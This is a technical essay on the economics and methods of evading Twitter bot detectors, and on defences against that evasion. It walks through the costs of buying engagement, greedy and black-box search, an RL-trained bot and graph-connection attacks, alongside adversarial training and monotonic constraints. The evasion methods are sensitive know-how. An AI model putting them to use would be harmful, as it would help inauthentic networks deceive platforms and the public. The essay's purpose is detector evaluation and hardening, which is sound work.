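The $2 price was for text written by a person. An operator can now generate a tweet with a language model for a tiny fraction of that, so $2 is no longer a valid lower bound.

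A recent experiment gives some idea of current prices for fake engagement. In *Social Media Manipulation for Sale*, written for the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in Riga, Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts (2026) tested how well seven platforms resist such purchases. Between September and November 2025, they bought engagement for non-political posts that they had created themselves. In a part of the test that used advertisements, they bought 17,442 comments for €121, or about 0.7 euro cents each, which is less than a two-hundredth of the 2018 price for a reply.

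The 2018 price, however, was for a post written for the customer's own account, while the 2025 comments came from other accounts. The April 2016 detector counts the replies an account posts, so the comments it receives would not change that feature. The average also combines very different results across platforms. Instagram ended up with 340% of the expected number of comments, X with about 25% and TikTok with none, so a delivered comment on X probably cost more than 0.7 cents.

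Language models don't fully explain the low price either. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* cites a 2022 study in which about €10 bought 200 comments on a typical post, or five cents each. Short, generic comments were already cheap by then. Language models may make a bigger difference to text that has to fit a conversation, which used to need a human writer. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues include an analysis by the company Cyabra, which found that newer fake accounts were using generated text and images to blend into existing discussions.

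If a post now costs one cent, the new average cost depends on how much of the original $35.7 average went on text. If all of it did, it would have paid for about 18 posts, which would now cost 18 cents. If all of it went on likes and retweets, the average would stay the same unless posting more could replace some of them. Kulynych and colleagues don't report the split, so the new average could be anywhere between 18 cents and $35.7.

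Cheaper text doesn't affect the 70% and 19% shares, because they depend on which features can change and in which direction. An account that couldn't reach "human" at $2 per post still can't when posts are free. If testers record each evasion as a number of posts, likes and retweets, they can later calculate its cost at current prices.

Likes and retweets have a further cost because platforms remove some of them. Four weeks after Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues bought fake engagement on X, 43% of it remained, compared with 62% in the 2024 round. At that rate, an operator who needs 100 likes to last four weeks has to buy about 230. The researchers' unit prices for likes are less certain, because they report the same total, €252, for their ordinary posts and for their advertisements. The total probably belongs to the advertising test, whose two parts add up to €251.

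An operator can also abandon a detected account and start another. The University of Cambridge maintains an index of what it costs to get a new account past a platform's phone-number check. For X, the worldwide average was $0.10 in the year to July 2025. The research article behind the index, *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), describes daily price tracking for 197 countries and more than 500 platforms. These figures cover only new accounts, not the cost of moving an existing one up a bucket. A new account has no history or followers, whereas the April 2016 detector was trained only on accounts with roughly 1,000 followers. Paying $35.7 to disguise an old account makes sense only if its history or audience is worth the extra cost over a new account.

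### Comparing the cost with the gain

Kireev and colleagues include that comparison in the attack. They call the value of a successful evasion its gain, and subtract the cost to get the attacker's utility:

$$u(x') = g(x') - C(x, x')$$

The attacker goes ahead only if the utility is at least a chosen margin $\tau$. If the changes don't affect the gain, each account effectively has its own budget of $g(x) - \tau$. For example, if an account is worth $50 to an operator who wants at least $10 of profit, its budget is $40. At a margin of zero, the operator accepts any evasion that at least breaks even.

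Comparing the cost of evasion with the value of the account can change which weaknesses matter most. Suppose 50 accounts worth $1 each can evade one detector for $5 per account, and a single account worth $10,000 can evade another for $100. An attacker would lose $4 on each evasion of the first detector but make $9,900 on the one evasion of the second, so the second detector's weakness matters more even though fewer accounts can evade it.

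To find affordable evasions, Kireev and colleagues use a rule called Universal Greedy. At each step it picks the change that raises the model's output most per unit of cost:

$$\frac{P(\text{human} \mid x') - P(\text{human} \mid x)}{C(x, x')}$$

Suppose the classifier rates an account 30% "human". More likes would raise it to 36% for $0.50, which is 12 percentage points per dollar. More replies would raise it to 52% for $2, or 11 points per dollar. An attacker following the rule buys the likes first and then, because 36% isn't enough, buys the replies as well. Like hill climbing, the rule doesn't allow earlier choices to be undone, so the attacker spends $2.50 when the replies alone would have worked for $2.

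Kireev and colleagues tested the rule on more than 3,400 accounts from the Gilani dataset, not just those in the lowest follower band. They averaged the results over a logistic regression, a set of boosted decision trees and a neural network for tabular data. They used the account's number of followers as the gain. Comparing that number directly with a cost in dollars values each follower at $1.

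| Spending limit for each account | Successful evasions |
|---|---|
| $1,000 | 80% |
| $10,000 | 85% |
| No limit | 87% |
| The account's gain | 22% |

Three other rules for choosing the next change gave results within three percentage points of these. The 87% isn't directly comparable with the 70% from the 2018 experiment, because Kireev and colleagues used different models and more popular accounts. They also allowed any positive value for a feature, so features could fall as well as rise.

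The 22% success rate doesn't fit the other results if the gain is the raw follower count. The lowest band in the Gilani dataset starts at 900 followers, so every account would have a budget of at least $900, and the success rate should be close to the 80% for a $1,000 limit. The researchers may have used a rescaled follower count, since other features in the dataset are normalised. Either way, the result doesn't show that only 22% of these accounts would be worth disguising at $1 per follower.

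Kireev and colleagues describe an attacker who can change an account's age, likes and retweets by buying accounts and interactions. They price tweets, replies, likes per tweet and retweets per tweet at the same $2 and $0.025 that Kulynych and colleagues used in 2018, but they do not price age. The experiment therefore does not estimate the cost of an older account, although two of the ten published evasions required one.

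Follower count is a questionable measure of gain because followers can be fake. Huang and Liu (2025), in *Economics of Social Media Fake Accounts*, model a market in which influencers buy fake followers to look more popular to consumers and advertisers. Fake followers may impress an advertiser, but they don't help an operator who wants people to read a message.

Buying followers also breaks the assumption that the attacker can't change the gain. If a fake follower costs less than $1 but counts as $1 of gain, an operator can increase the calculated utility indefinitely by buying more. Kireev and colleagues tested a changeable gain on card payments, where the gain was the size of the payment and each extra dollar of gain cost a dollar. The results against undefended models barely changed. But raising the gain at that price brings no profit by itself, so the test doesn't show what happens when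 an extra dollar of gain costs less than a dollar. A tester could instead value an account by the clicks, sales or genuine readers it brings its operator.

### When the attacker can see only scores

Universal Greedy needs only the model's output for each altered account, not the model's weights, so a black-box attacker who receives scores can run it.

An attacker who sees exact scores from a detector like the April 2016 one can learn almost everything the weights would show. The detector's score is a sum of separate contributions, and anyone who knows the probability can calculate the score from it.

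If two feature lists differ only in the reply bucket, the difference between their scores is the gain from that change. Measuring the gain from every single-feature change takes at most 215 comparisons with the starting list, 19 for each of the 11 numeric features and six for the app switches. The dynamic programming method described earlier needs only these gains to find the smallest set of changes. Keeping the weights secret therefore gives very little protection if people can submit any feature list and receive an exact probability.

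Submitting real accounts is much slower, because the operator would need an account with each combination of features, and the monthly counts take a month to build up. For a realistic black-box estimate, a tester should therefore limit the number of queries and require each one to describe an account that could exist.

In a second experiment, Kulynych and colleagues showed how well an attack can work using only a classifier's scores. The classifier guesses from encrypted traffic whether someone is visiting a monitored website. The attacker is an internet user protecting their privacy, who can add dummy packets but can't remove any. Hill climbing guided by the score succeeded for all 577 recordings. It added an average of 12 packets, and never more than 52, to recordings with an average length of 1,750. The classifier was non-linear and 97.8% accurate on ordinary traffic, so neither accuracy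 nor a more complicated model prevented evasion with few added packets.

### When the attacker can see nothing

An attacker who can't query the detector can train a substitute, find an evasion against that, and hope it works on the real one. Kulynych and colleagues tested this kind of transfer by taking the adversarial examples they had built against the logistic regression and giving them to four other models:

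| Model | Accuracy | Basic examples that fooled it | High-confidence examples that fooled it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger neural network (layers of 2,000 and 500 units) | 80% | 49% | 84% |
| Smaller neural network (layers of 20 and 10 units) | 83% | 38% | 95% |
| Boosted decision trees | 87% | 74% | 95% |
| Support vector machine with a curved boundary | 88% | 73% | 100% |

Kulynych and colleagues suggest that a basic example often exploits a weakness specific to the model it was built against. A high-confidence example needs more changes, so it looks more like the human accounts in the training data, and other models also label it "human".

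The safety margin is a simpler possible explanation. A basic example may finish at 50.1% "human", so a second model that rates the account even slightly lower will label it "bot". A high-confidence example has a margin of 1.1 points. Among examples that finish at the same probability, those with more changes should transfer better if resemblance to humans matters, but the number of changes should make no difference if only the margin matters.

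Hiding the model's weights seems to hinder the attacker only slightly in this experiment. The high-confidence attack takes 3.9 changes on average, compared with 2.2 for the basic attack, and fools every other model at least 84% of the time. High confidence is harder to reach for an attacker who can only buy changes. Purchases achieved the basic goal for 70% of accounts but the high-confidence goal for only 19%. If purchased evasions transferred at the same rates, the basic attack would fool another model for 27% to 52% of accounts, and the high-confidence attack for 16% to 19%. Such an attacker might therefore do better with the basic attack, even though more of its evasions would fail on other models. This is a rough estimate because nobody has tested purchased evasions against other models on these accounts.

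The two less accurate models were harder to evade with basic examples, but they weren't necessarily more robust. The support vector machine and the decision trees were about as accurate as the logistic regression, so they probably classified more accounts the same way it did, including the altered ones. A model that makes different mistakes will reject some examples built against the logistic regression, but it may be just as easy to evade with examples built against the model itself.

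Some apparent transfers may not result from the attack, because the second model may already have labelled the account "human" before any changes, especially if the account belonged to a person whom the logistic regression had mislabelled. Kulynych and colleagues don't report how often this happened. A tester should count only accounts that the second model labelled "bot" before the changes. The number of examples is also unclear, because no whole number of accounts out of 41 rounds to 38% or 74%.

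### Why shared training data flatters transfer

All five models learned from the same accounts, features and student labels. If the students treated an automation app as evidence of a bot, every model could learn to do so, and removing the app would help an account evade all of them. Several models may also learn the same chance pattern. For example, if the few dozen training accounts in one bucket happened to be mostly human, they may associate that bucket with humans.

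A real attacker would usually have to collect other accounts, label them in some other way and guess which features the detector uses. The changes that work best against the substitute might then differ from those that work best against the detector. Hays and colleagues found that a model trained on the Gilani accounts does roughly as well as guessing on other datasets. Two detectors that classify ordinary accounts so differently are unlikely to share most of their weaknesses.

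Disagreement can also make transfer look better than it is. A detector that misses half of all bots will label about half of a set of altered bots "human" even if the alterations do nothing. A more realistic test would split the data by source, train the substitute on one part and the target on another, and measure the attack's contribution as the difference between the target's mistakes before and after the changes.

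### A bot that learns what to do next

Le and colleagues replaced the one-off search with a simulated bot trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and gradually favours those that earn more reward. The bot earned reward for gaining followers who could spread its messages widely and for avoiding detection for longer.

The program had two parts. The first chose whether the next activity would be a tweet, retweet, reply or mention. If the activity involved another user, the second chose which user. The detector, the random forest built on activity counts and ratios, checked the bot after every 20 activities and removed it if it looked automated. The bot had no access to the detector's weights or scores, so removal was its only feedback.

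The researchers trained the bot on artificial social networks and tested it on 90 real ones, reconstructed from the spread of popular news articles on Twitter in early 2021. 98% of the bots were still undetected when they had gained every account in the network as a follower. That share fell to 64% or 56% when the researchers kept the part of the program that chose activities but used a standard method to choose which accounts to pursue. The standard method pursued the most influential accounts early, while the full program started with ordinary accounts. In the simulation, influential accounts could take up to three interactions to win over, so pursuing them too early disrupted the pattern of activity that kept the bot hidden.

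In this design, every count comes from a sequence of activities, so the counts and ratios are always consistent, which editing a feature list doesn't guarantee. For example, the program can't add a retweet without raising both the retweet total and the retweet-to-tweet ratio. The bot must also gain followers, because staying hidden without gaining them earns little reward.

The 98% figure comes from a simulation that favoured the bot. Simulated users always followed it after enough interactions, whereas real people may never do so. The detector didn't use account age, posting apps, the text of posts or the network of followers, so the bot didn't have to disguise them. The bot could also learn from many removals during training, but a real operator loses an account each time. Le and colleagues chose not to test the bot against a working detection service, to reduce the risk of misuse.

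The experiment measures how long a bot can keep adapting before a detector catches it, not the fewest changes it would need to evade detection. The main warning for a detector's owner is that yes-or-no feedback can be enough for an attacker to learn from if there is plenty of it.

### Detectors that use an account's connections

Some newer detectors are graph neural networks, which judge an account partly by the accounts it is connected to. Attackers seem to have less control over these connections, because an operator can decide whom a bot follows but not who follows it back. *BOCLOAK* (Mukherjee, Alom and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this limit protects the detectors.

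The attacker can add or remove only the bot's own connections, and can't make a human follow the bot or change any other account. The attacker also can't query the detector or see its scores. In the main test, the attacker could change just one connection. Following an account is free, so this change takes very little money or effort.

The attack, also called BOCLOAK, starts from bots that already pass as human. It compares the accounts around them with those around real humans using optimal transport, which measures the least effort needed to turn one distribution into another. It then gives the target bot a similar connection. The attack copies bots instead of humans because a successful bot is more likely to have connections that serve a bot's purpose, such as promotion.

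They compared BOCLOAK with four older attacks on graph neural networks, using 50 correctly detected bots in each setting. The results for BotRGCN, one of the detectors, show how much the limits matter:

| Dataset | Best older attack, without the limits | Best older attack, with the limits | BOCLOAK, with the limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cresci-15 | 99% | 4% | 99% |
| TwiBot-22 | 84% | 9% | 87% |
| BotSim-24 | 57% | 2% | 58% |

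Results were similar for two other detectors. Across all three, none of the older attacks succeeded more than 14% of the time against an undefended detector once the limits applied. A tester who used only those attacks would have concluded that realistic limits make the detectors safe, even though an attack designed for those limits succeeded in most cases. *CaFA* reported the same problem for tabular data.

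Part of the explanation may be that the detectors are fragile. Mukherjee and colleagues also added new bots to each network and gave them connections. On Cresci-15 and TwiBot-22, BOCLOAK's new bots evaded detection more than 90% of the time with one to three connections, but 20 random connections also worked on the easier datasets. Random connections failed on BotSim-24, a harder dataset that simulates bots driven by language models. The attacker could also choose a new bot's username and description, so the connections may not fully explain the results.

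The researchers also report that a single human follower can mislead a detector in 81.5% of cases. They base this on counts of connections among existing bots, which show that bots with human followers are often misclassified. People may be more willing to follow bots that already look human, so the counts don't prove that gaining one follower would change a bot's label.

The attacker in this study has no access to the model but has the network it was trained on, including the labels, which is a large advantage, much like the shared training data in the transfer experiment. The attacker also needs to know which bots the detector has missed. Mukherjee and colleagues assume that an operator can infer this from which accounts the platform removes and which stay active. But a platform may leave a detected bot online for reasons such as a pending review or a rule that permits harmless automation,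 so the attacker could copy an account that the detector already recognises.

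## Making the classifier harder to evade

A defence works if it makes even the easiest evasion harder for many bots, or makes evasion impossible for them, without causing the detector to miss many more bots or flag many more people. Removing features is the easiest defence to try first because it needs no new method.

### Dropping what an attacker can buy

If a detector ignores a feature, changing that feature can't affect the label. Kireev and colleagues measured how much accuracy this costs. They set every feature their attacker could edit to zero, in both training and testing, and compared the result with a normal model:

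| Data | All features | Editable features removed | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter accounts | 77.5% | 77.3% | 56.6% |
| Card payments | 75.5% | 68.5% | 50.0% |
| Home loans | 68.0% | 55.6% | 50.1% |

An attacker who can change only the removed features cannot evade a model trained without them. On the Twitter accounts, removing these features adds only two mistakes per 1,000 accounts. On the home loans, the attacker could edit 28 of the 33 features, and a model using only the other five is barely better than guessing.

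The Twitter result is reassuring only about the four features that Kireev and colleagues priced: tweets, replies, likes per tweet, and retweets per tweet. These don't include posting apps, which changed in all ten of the published evasions. The model without editable features may depend on posting apps. It was built from 19 numeric features, while the April 2016 detector has 11 after the same three exclusions. Gilani's seven app categories, written as numbers, and the follower count would account for the other eight. If those are the extra features, the 77.3% depends partly on posting apps, which an operator can change for free.

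Easily changed features aren't always this redundant on Twitter. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties*, trained models to detect spam links in tweets. Four of their 25 features were trivial to change: the counts of mentions, hashtags and tweets, and the share of tweets with links. A model with all 25 features caught 99.0% of the spam links, while a similar model without those four caught 79.9%.

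Accuracy alone also doesn't show which kind of mistake a detector makes. A detector that is 77.3% accurate makes 227 mistakes per 1,000 accounts, and these could be mostly missed bots or mostly people wrongly flagged as bots. Kireev and colleagues don't report the split, so an owner who drops features should compare both error rates before and after.

### Weighting features by how hard they are to fake

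A less drastic option is to keep cheap features but rely more on expensive ones. Yang, Harkreader and Gu, in *Empirical Evaluation and New Design for Fighting Evolving Twitter Spammers* (2013), made an early attempt to rank features this way. They defined the robustness of a feature $F$ as the spammer's cost of evading it minus the profit from the spamming that evasion makes possible:

$$R(F) = C(F) - P(F)$$

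Twenty-five features were rated low, medium or high for the money, time and effort needed to change them, because the data to put numbers on most of these quantities wasn't available. Number of tweets, share of tweets with links, and share of replies or retweets all rated low, because software can post harmless tweets in bulk. Account age rated high, as did three features that depend on whom an account's contacts know or how popular they are.

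The feature most closely related to posting apps is the share of tweets sent through unregistered software, which was rated medium. If the detector allows a share of up to 10%, a spammer who sends 100 tweets through such software has to post another 900 through the website. Yang, Harkreader and Gu assumed that posting through the website is much harder, but that assumption fails if software can operate the website too.

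When used to compare features, the formula counts the same money many times because it subtracts the whole account's profit separately for each feature. The cost term is more useful, and a tester can put it directly into the transformation graph.

Features that are hard to fake aren't necessarily informative. One feature rated highly for robustness compares how many accounts a user follows with the typical popularity of those accounts. It ranked 16th or 17th out of 18 on all three measures of usefulness that Yang, Harkreader and Gu tried. The share of tweets from unregistered software ranked first on two of them. Their final detector used all 18 features, half of which had low robustness ratings, so its results don't show how well robust features would do alone.

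The high rating for account age is justified only if old accounts are expensive. Yang, Harkreader and Gu cite a bid of $1,550 for an account with about 1,390 followers. Chen and colleagues later analysed 6,125 advertisements for Twitter accounts and found an average price of $298 for accounts with usernames of five or more characters. Either amount would deter someone running thousands of disposable accounts, but perhaps not someone who needs one convincing account.

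### What the account-history result shows

Katyal makes the strongest recent case for relying on an account's history. A random forest reached an AUC of 0.977 with account features, 0.830 with text features, and 0.981 with both. AUC is the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen bot a higher bot score than a randomly chosen human.

Katyal lowered the text model's AUC from 0.842 to 0.785 by rewriting the tweets of bots in a separate test set. Replacing the values of the model's text features with values drawn from human accounts lowered it to 0.466, which is worse than guessing. The account model stayed at 0.981 only because neither attack changed its inputs.

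The number of accounts a user follows looks easy to change directly, and three features that depend on it had 28% of the total importance in the combined model. Account age, the most important single feature, had 14%. On a logarithmic average, the humans followed about 400 accounts and the bots about 18. A bot's operator can make it follow another 380 accounts for free. This would also raise its ratio of accounts followed to followers, which tends to be higher among bots. But for a bot with the average 175 followers, the new ratio would be about 2.3, well within the normal range for humans in the data.

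Twitter's verification badge has also become much less useful for telling bots from humans. Among these accounts from 2017 and 2018, 46% of humans and 1% of bots had a badge, but users have been able to buy one since late 2022. Katyal acknowledges this, and also that an operator can buy an old account. A direct test of the account model would run the search from earlier sections on it, allowing an operator to follow people, fill in the profile, buy a badge and wait.

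### Training on altered accounts

Adversarial training keeps the editable features but trains the model on altered accounts that still have their correct labels. At each step, the training program looks for the most damaging alteration within a budget $\varepsilon$, then adjusts the model's weights $\theta$ to handle it better:

$$\min_\theta \sum_{(x,y)} \; \max_{c(x,x') \le \varepsilon} \ell(f_\theta(x'), y)$$

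Here $c(x,x')$ is the cost of the alteration and $\ell$ measures how wrong the model is. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* identifies adversarial training as the most common defence, used in 18 studies.

Graph search is too slow to use in training, because finding one altered example can take thousands of queries to the model, and training needs new examples every time the weights change. Kireev and colleagues therefore replaced the graph with a continuous region that contains every alteration within the attacker's budget.

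The cost model sets a price per unit for changing a numeric feature, and the price can differ between increases and decreases. For a one-hot feature, the cost is the lowest price of any change to that feature, multiplied by half the L1 distance between the old and new bits. For example, changing the type of payment card costs $20, so moving 0.3 from one card's bit to another's costs $6. Such fractional changes can't happen in practice, but the region of allowed changes also contains the real ones, so a classifier that resists everything in the region resists those too. It may lose some accuracy by resisting changes that can't happen.

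The program then searches this region in small steps:

1. It changes the features in the direction that increases the model's error fastest.
2. If the result is over budget, it moves to the nearest point that the attacker can afford. This is the projection.
3. After 20 rounds, it updates the model's weights using the altered examples.

If $\delta_i$ is the planned change to feature $i$ and $w_i$ is its price per unit, the projection shrinks each change according to its price:

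$$\delta_i^* = \text{sign}(\delta_i)\,\max(|\delta_i| - \lambda w_i,\; 0)$$

The program sets $\lambda$ so that the total cost equals the budget. For example, an attacker with $3 might plan to raise one feature by 3 units at $1 each and another by 2 units at $2 each, which would cost $7. With $\lambda = 0.8$, the changes shrink to 2.2 and 0.4 units, which cost $2.20 and $0.80.

The April 2016 detector's buckets would need a different encoding. L1 distance is the same between near buckets as between far ones, so a region that allows a move to the next bucket would also let an attacker move three buckets, from 13–16 tweets to 27–55.6. The owner could instead write a 1 for every bucket edge that the value has passed. The three-bucket move would then change 0 0 0 to 1 1 1, which is an L1 distance of 3.

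On the card payment data, training for an assumed attacker budget worked as intended, since attackers made a worthwhile profit only when they spent more than that budget. But training for a budget of $30 lowered accuracy so much that removing the editable features was the better choice.

This method barely helped on the home loans against attackers who adjusted their spending to the size of the loan, and one setting even increased their profit. Kireev and colleagues therefore tried utility-bounded training, which sets the budget for each example to the attacker's gain minus a profit margin $\tau$. This focuses training on the examples most worth attacking. With a margin of $1 million, it cut the success rate of attacks on the loan model by 40% with no loss of accuracy. It also protected about as well as the fixed budget against attackers who ignored profit, so it is the safer choice when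 the owner doesn't know the attacker's aims.

When Kireev and colleagues let attackers raise the gain as well, utility-bounded training still helped, but stricter training no longer gave consistently better protection.

Kireev and colleagues didn't run either kind of training on the Twitter accounts. Removing the editable features had already given complete protection against their attacker and lowered accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, so a more complicated defence had almost nothing left to improve. But if posting apps are editable too, removing them might lower accuracy much more, and adversarial training might then recover some of the loss.

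The choice of costs also matters. *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* (2019) applies cost-based training to spam links on Twitter, using a separate limit for each feature. Kireev and colleagues object that separate limits don't account for the attacker's total cost. An attacker who can afford any one of ten changes may not be able to afford all ten, and a model trained to resist all ten at once loses accuracy unnecessarily.

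### Scores that cheap changes can't improve

Another approach is to restrict the model so that a cheap change never helps. If adding replies is cheap, the owner can require that the "human" score never rises as replies increase. In the April 2016 detector, this means that the weights of the reply buckets can't increase from one bucket to the next:

$$w_{j,1} \ge w_{j,2} \ge \dots \ge w_{j,20}$$

If this rule applied to all four features that Kulynych and colleagues let an attacker buy, no purchase in their test could raise an account's score. The share of bots that could buy a "human" label would fall from 70% to zero, although an operator could still switch posting apps.

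If humans really do reply more than bots, the best model under a one-way rule gives every reply bucket the same weight, which amounts to dropping the feature. The rule keeps useful information only when the change that is easy to make already makes an account look suspicious, as with following very large numbers of people.

If the score can't rise as likes per tweet increase, it may still rise as that average falls, and an operator can lower the average by posting tweets that nobody likes. The owner can close this loophole by using the total number of likes instead.

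Chen and colleagues tested one-way rules on 40,000 Twitter accounts, some of them spammers. Their model had to become more suspicious, or stay the same, as an account followed more people or posted a larger share of links. It had to become less suspicious, or stay the same, as the account aged or gained followers. They also defined four other properties:

- Stability limits how far any one cheap feature can move the score.
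- High confidence means that changing one cheap feature can't clear an account that the model rates at least 98% likely to be a spammer.
- Redundancy requires an attacker to change cheap features from at least two different groups to clear such an account.
- Small neighbourhood limits the effect of slight changes to all features at once.

In a detector that adds up separate contributions, stability limits how far changing any one feature can move the score. If the limit is 1, a bot with a score of −4.4 needs to change at least five features to evade detection. Chen and colleagues used a looser limit of 8, which is enough to take an account from 98% "spammer" to under 2%, so they also needed the high-confidence rule. That rule protects only accounts that the model already classifies with near certainty. Of the four published bots in the earlier table, only C and D started above 98% "bot".

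To enforce these rules, Chen and colleagues added decision trees to the model one at a time. After each addition, a separate program searched all possible feature lists for a pair that broke a rule. If it found one, they retrained the model to correct that pair and searched again. The finished model obeys the rules for every possible account, which measuring minimal costs on a test set can't guarantee. Training on the spammer data took a median of 29 hours, compared with a minute for an ordinary model.

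These results come from spammers, not from accounts labelled for automation. The same rules might cost the April 2016 detector more or less.

### Coarser buckets

Kulynych and colleagues chose 20 buckets for accuracy, and they didn't compare the robustness of different numbers. Using fewer would have two opposing effects.

Wider buckets leave fewer accidental weaknesses for an attacker to exploit. With 5 buckets instead of 20, the classifier learns each weight from four times as many training accounts, which roughly halves the random error in that weight.

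Merging buckets can also make each remaining step in the score larger. Suppose the "human" score rises by 0.1 at each step through 20 tweet buckets. If those are merged into five, each step is about 0.4, so an account just below one of the remaining edges gains four times as much from a single tweet. Fewer accounts are that close to an edge, so coarser buckets may make most bots harder to disguise but a few easier. To check this, the classifier's owner would have to measure the tweets and days needed to evade it, not the number of bucket moves.

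### Consistency checks

A detector can also reject feature lists that contradict themselves, such as one with two app categories but only one app. Genuine records don't contain these contradictions, but careless attacks introduce them. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* describes constraint augmentation, which uses such consistency rules, as the only defence designed specifically for tabular data. These checks can miss attacks such as *CaFA*, which produces altered records that obey the rules.

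Consistency checks don't catch a real account that has changed its behaviour. The platform calculates the bot detector's features from the account's actual posts, so they always agree with each other, however deceptive the account is. The checks can stop someone from probing the detector with invented feature lists, and they stop a tester from counting evasions that no real account could carry out.

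Comparing an account with its own past might make the classifier harder to evade. An account that drops its automation app, starts posting from a phone and halves its output in the same month has made much the same changes as the published evasions. Katyal suggests looking for such sudden changes to catch old accounts that have changed owners, but didn't test the idea. This check would also flag people who buy a new phone or return from a long holiday, so it may be better to have a person review flagged accounts than to suspend them.

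### Missed bots and wrongly flagged people

Some of these studies report both kinds of error. The figures below compare each detector before and after the change, on accounts or links that nobody had altered:

| Change | Missed | Wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Account features instead of text (Katyal) | 32.2% → 11.8% | 13.0% → 3.4% |
| Ten new features, some hard to fake (Yang, Harkreader and Gu) | 26.3% → 15.2% | 1.3% → 0.4% |
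| Cheap features removed, spam links (Chen and colleagues) | 1.0% → 20.1% | 1.5% → not reported |
| One-way rules, spammers (Chen and colleagues) | 13.0% → 13.3% | 2.3% → 2.7% |
| All five properties, spammers (Chen and colleagues) | 13.0% → 18.4% | 2.3% → 2.4% |

Better features can reduce both errors, while restrictions on the model usually increase at least one. One-way rules raise the share of genuine accounts wrongly flagged by 0.4 percentage points, which would mean 4,000 more on a platform with a million genuine accounts.

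How much a one-way rule weakens detection depends on the form of the model. When Chen and colleagues applied one to a linear model of the raw counts, the model missed 29.9% of spammers. The April 2016 detector is also linear, but its buckets let each feature's contribution level off or jump, so the rule should weaken it less.

Whether a flag is wrong depends on the definition of a bot. Yang, Harkreader and Gu ran their detector on 3,500 new accounts and checked the 70 it flagged. They found 37 spammers, 25 suspicious advertisers and 8 accounts that were neither. The share of wrong flags is 11% if the advertisers count as spammers and 47% if they don't.

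Kireev and colleagues report only accuracy for adversarial training, not separate rates for wrongly flagged people and missed bots. Training only on altered bots will probably lead to more wrongly flagged people, because the model becomes more likely to classify accounts that look nearly human as bots. The classifier's owner would have to measure both error rates on their own data for coarser buckets and for comparisons with an account's past.

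### What a robustness report should state

Kulynych and colleagues propose minimal adversarial cost as a measure of a model's security. A single average is hard to interpret without the choices behind it. For the April 2016 detector, a report would include the following:

| Item | April 2016 detector |
|---|---|
| Permitted changes | Any numeric feature up or down one bucket, any app category on or off |
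| Costs | Every change counts equally, or dollar prices for four features |
| Confidence level | 50% or 75% "human" |
| Number of buckets | 20, with edges at quantiles of the training data |
| Share of accounts with no evasion | With purchases only, 30% at the 50% level and 81% at the 75% level |
| Distribution of minimal costs | Mean of 2.2 changes and standard deviation of 1.6 at the 50% level |

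It matters how the number of changes needed to evade the detector varies between bots, because an average can hide the easiest evasions. The mean is three if every bot needs three changes, and also if half need one and half need five. An attacker limited to two changes can disguise none of the bots in the first case but half of them in the second. A report can show this variation by listing the share of bots that can evade the detector with one change, two changes and so on.

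The report should give the share of bots that cannot evade the classifier alongside the average number of changes the others need. Suppose four bots need 1, 1, 2 and 8 changes, an average of 3. If a defence makes evasion impossible for the fourth bot, the average for the remaining three is 1.3, so the classifier appears weaker although it has improved. The report should also separate accounts for which the search proved that no evasion exists from those for which it ran out of time.

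Bots that the detector misses from the start need no changes at all, so a comparison between two detectors should count them at a cost of zero. If a detector misses a share $m$ of bots, and a share $q$ of those it catches can evade it within some budget, the total share that gets through is:

$$m + (1 - m)\,q$$

When nobody tries to evade them, the plain spammer model from Chen and colleagues misses 13.0% of spammers and the fully restricted model misses 18.4%. If half of the spammers that the plain model catches could evade it within the budget, it would miss 56.5% in total. The restricted model would then miss fewer, as long as less than about 47% of the spammers it catches could evade it.
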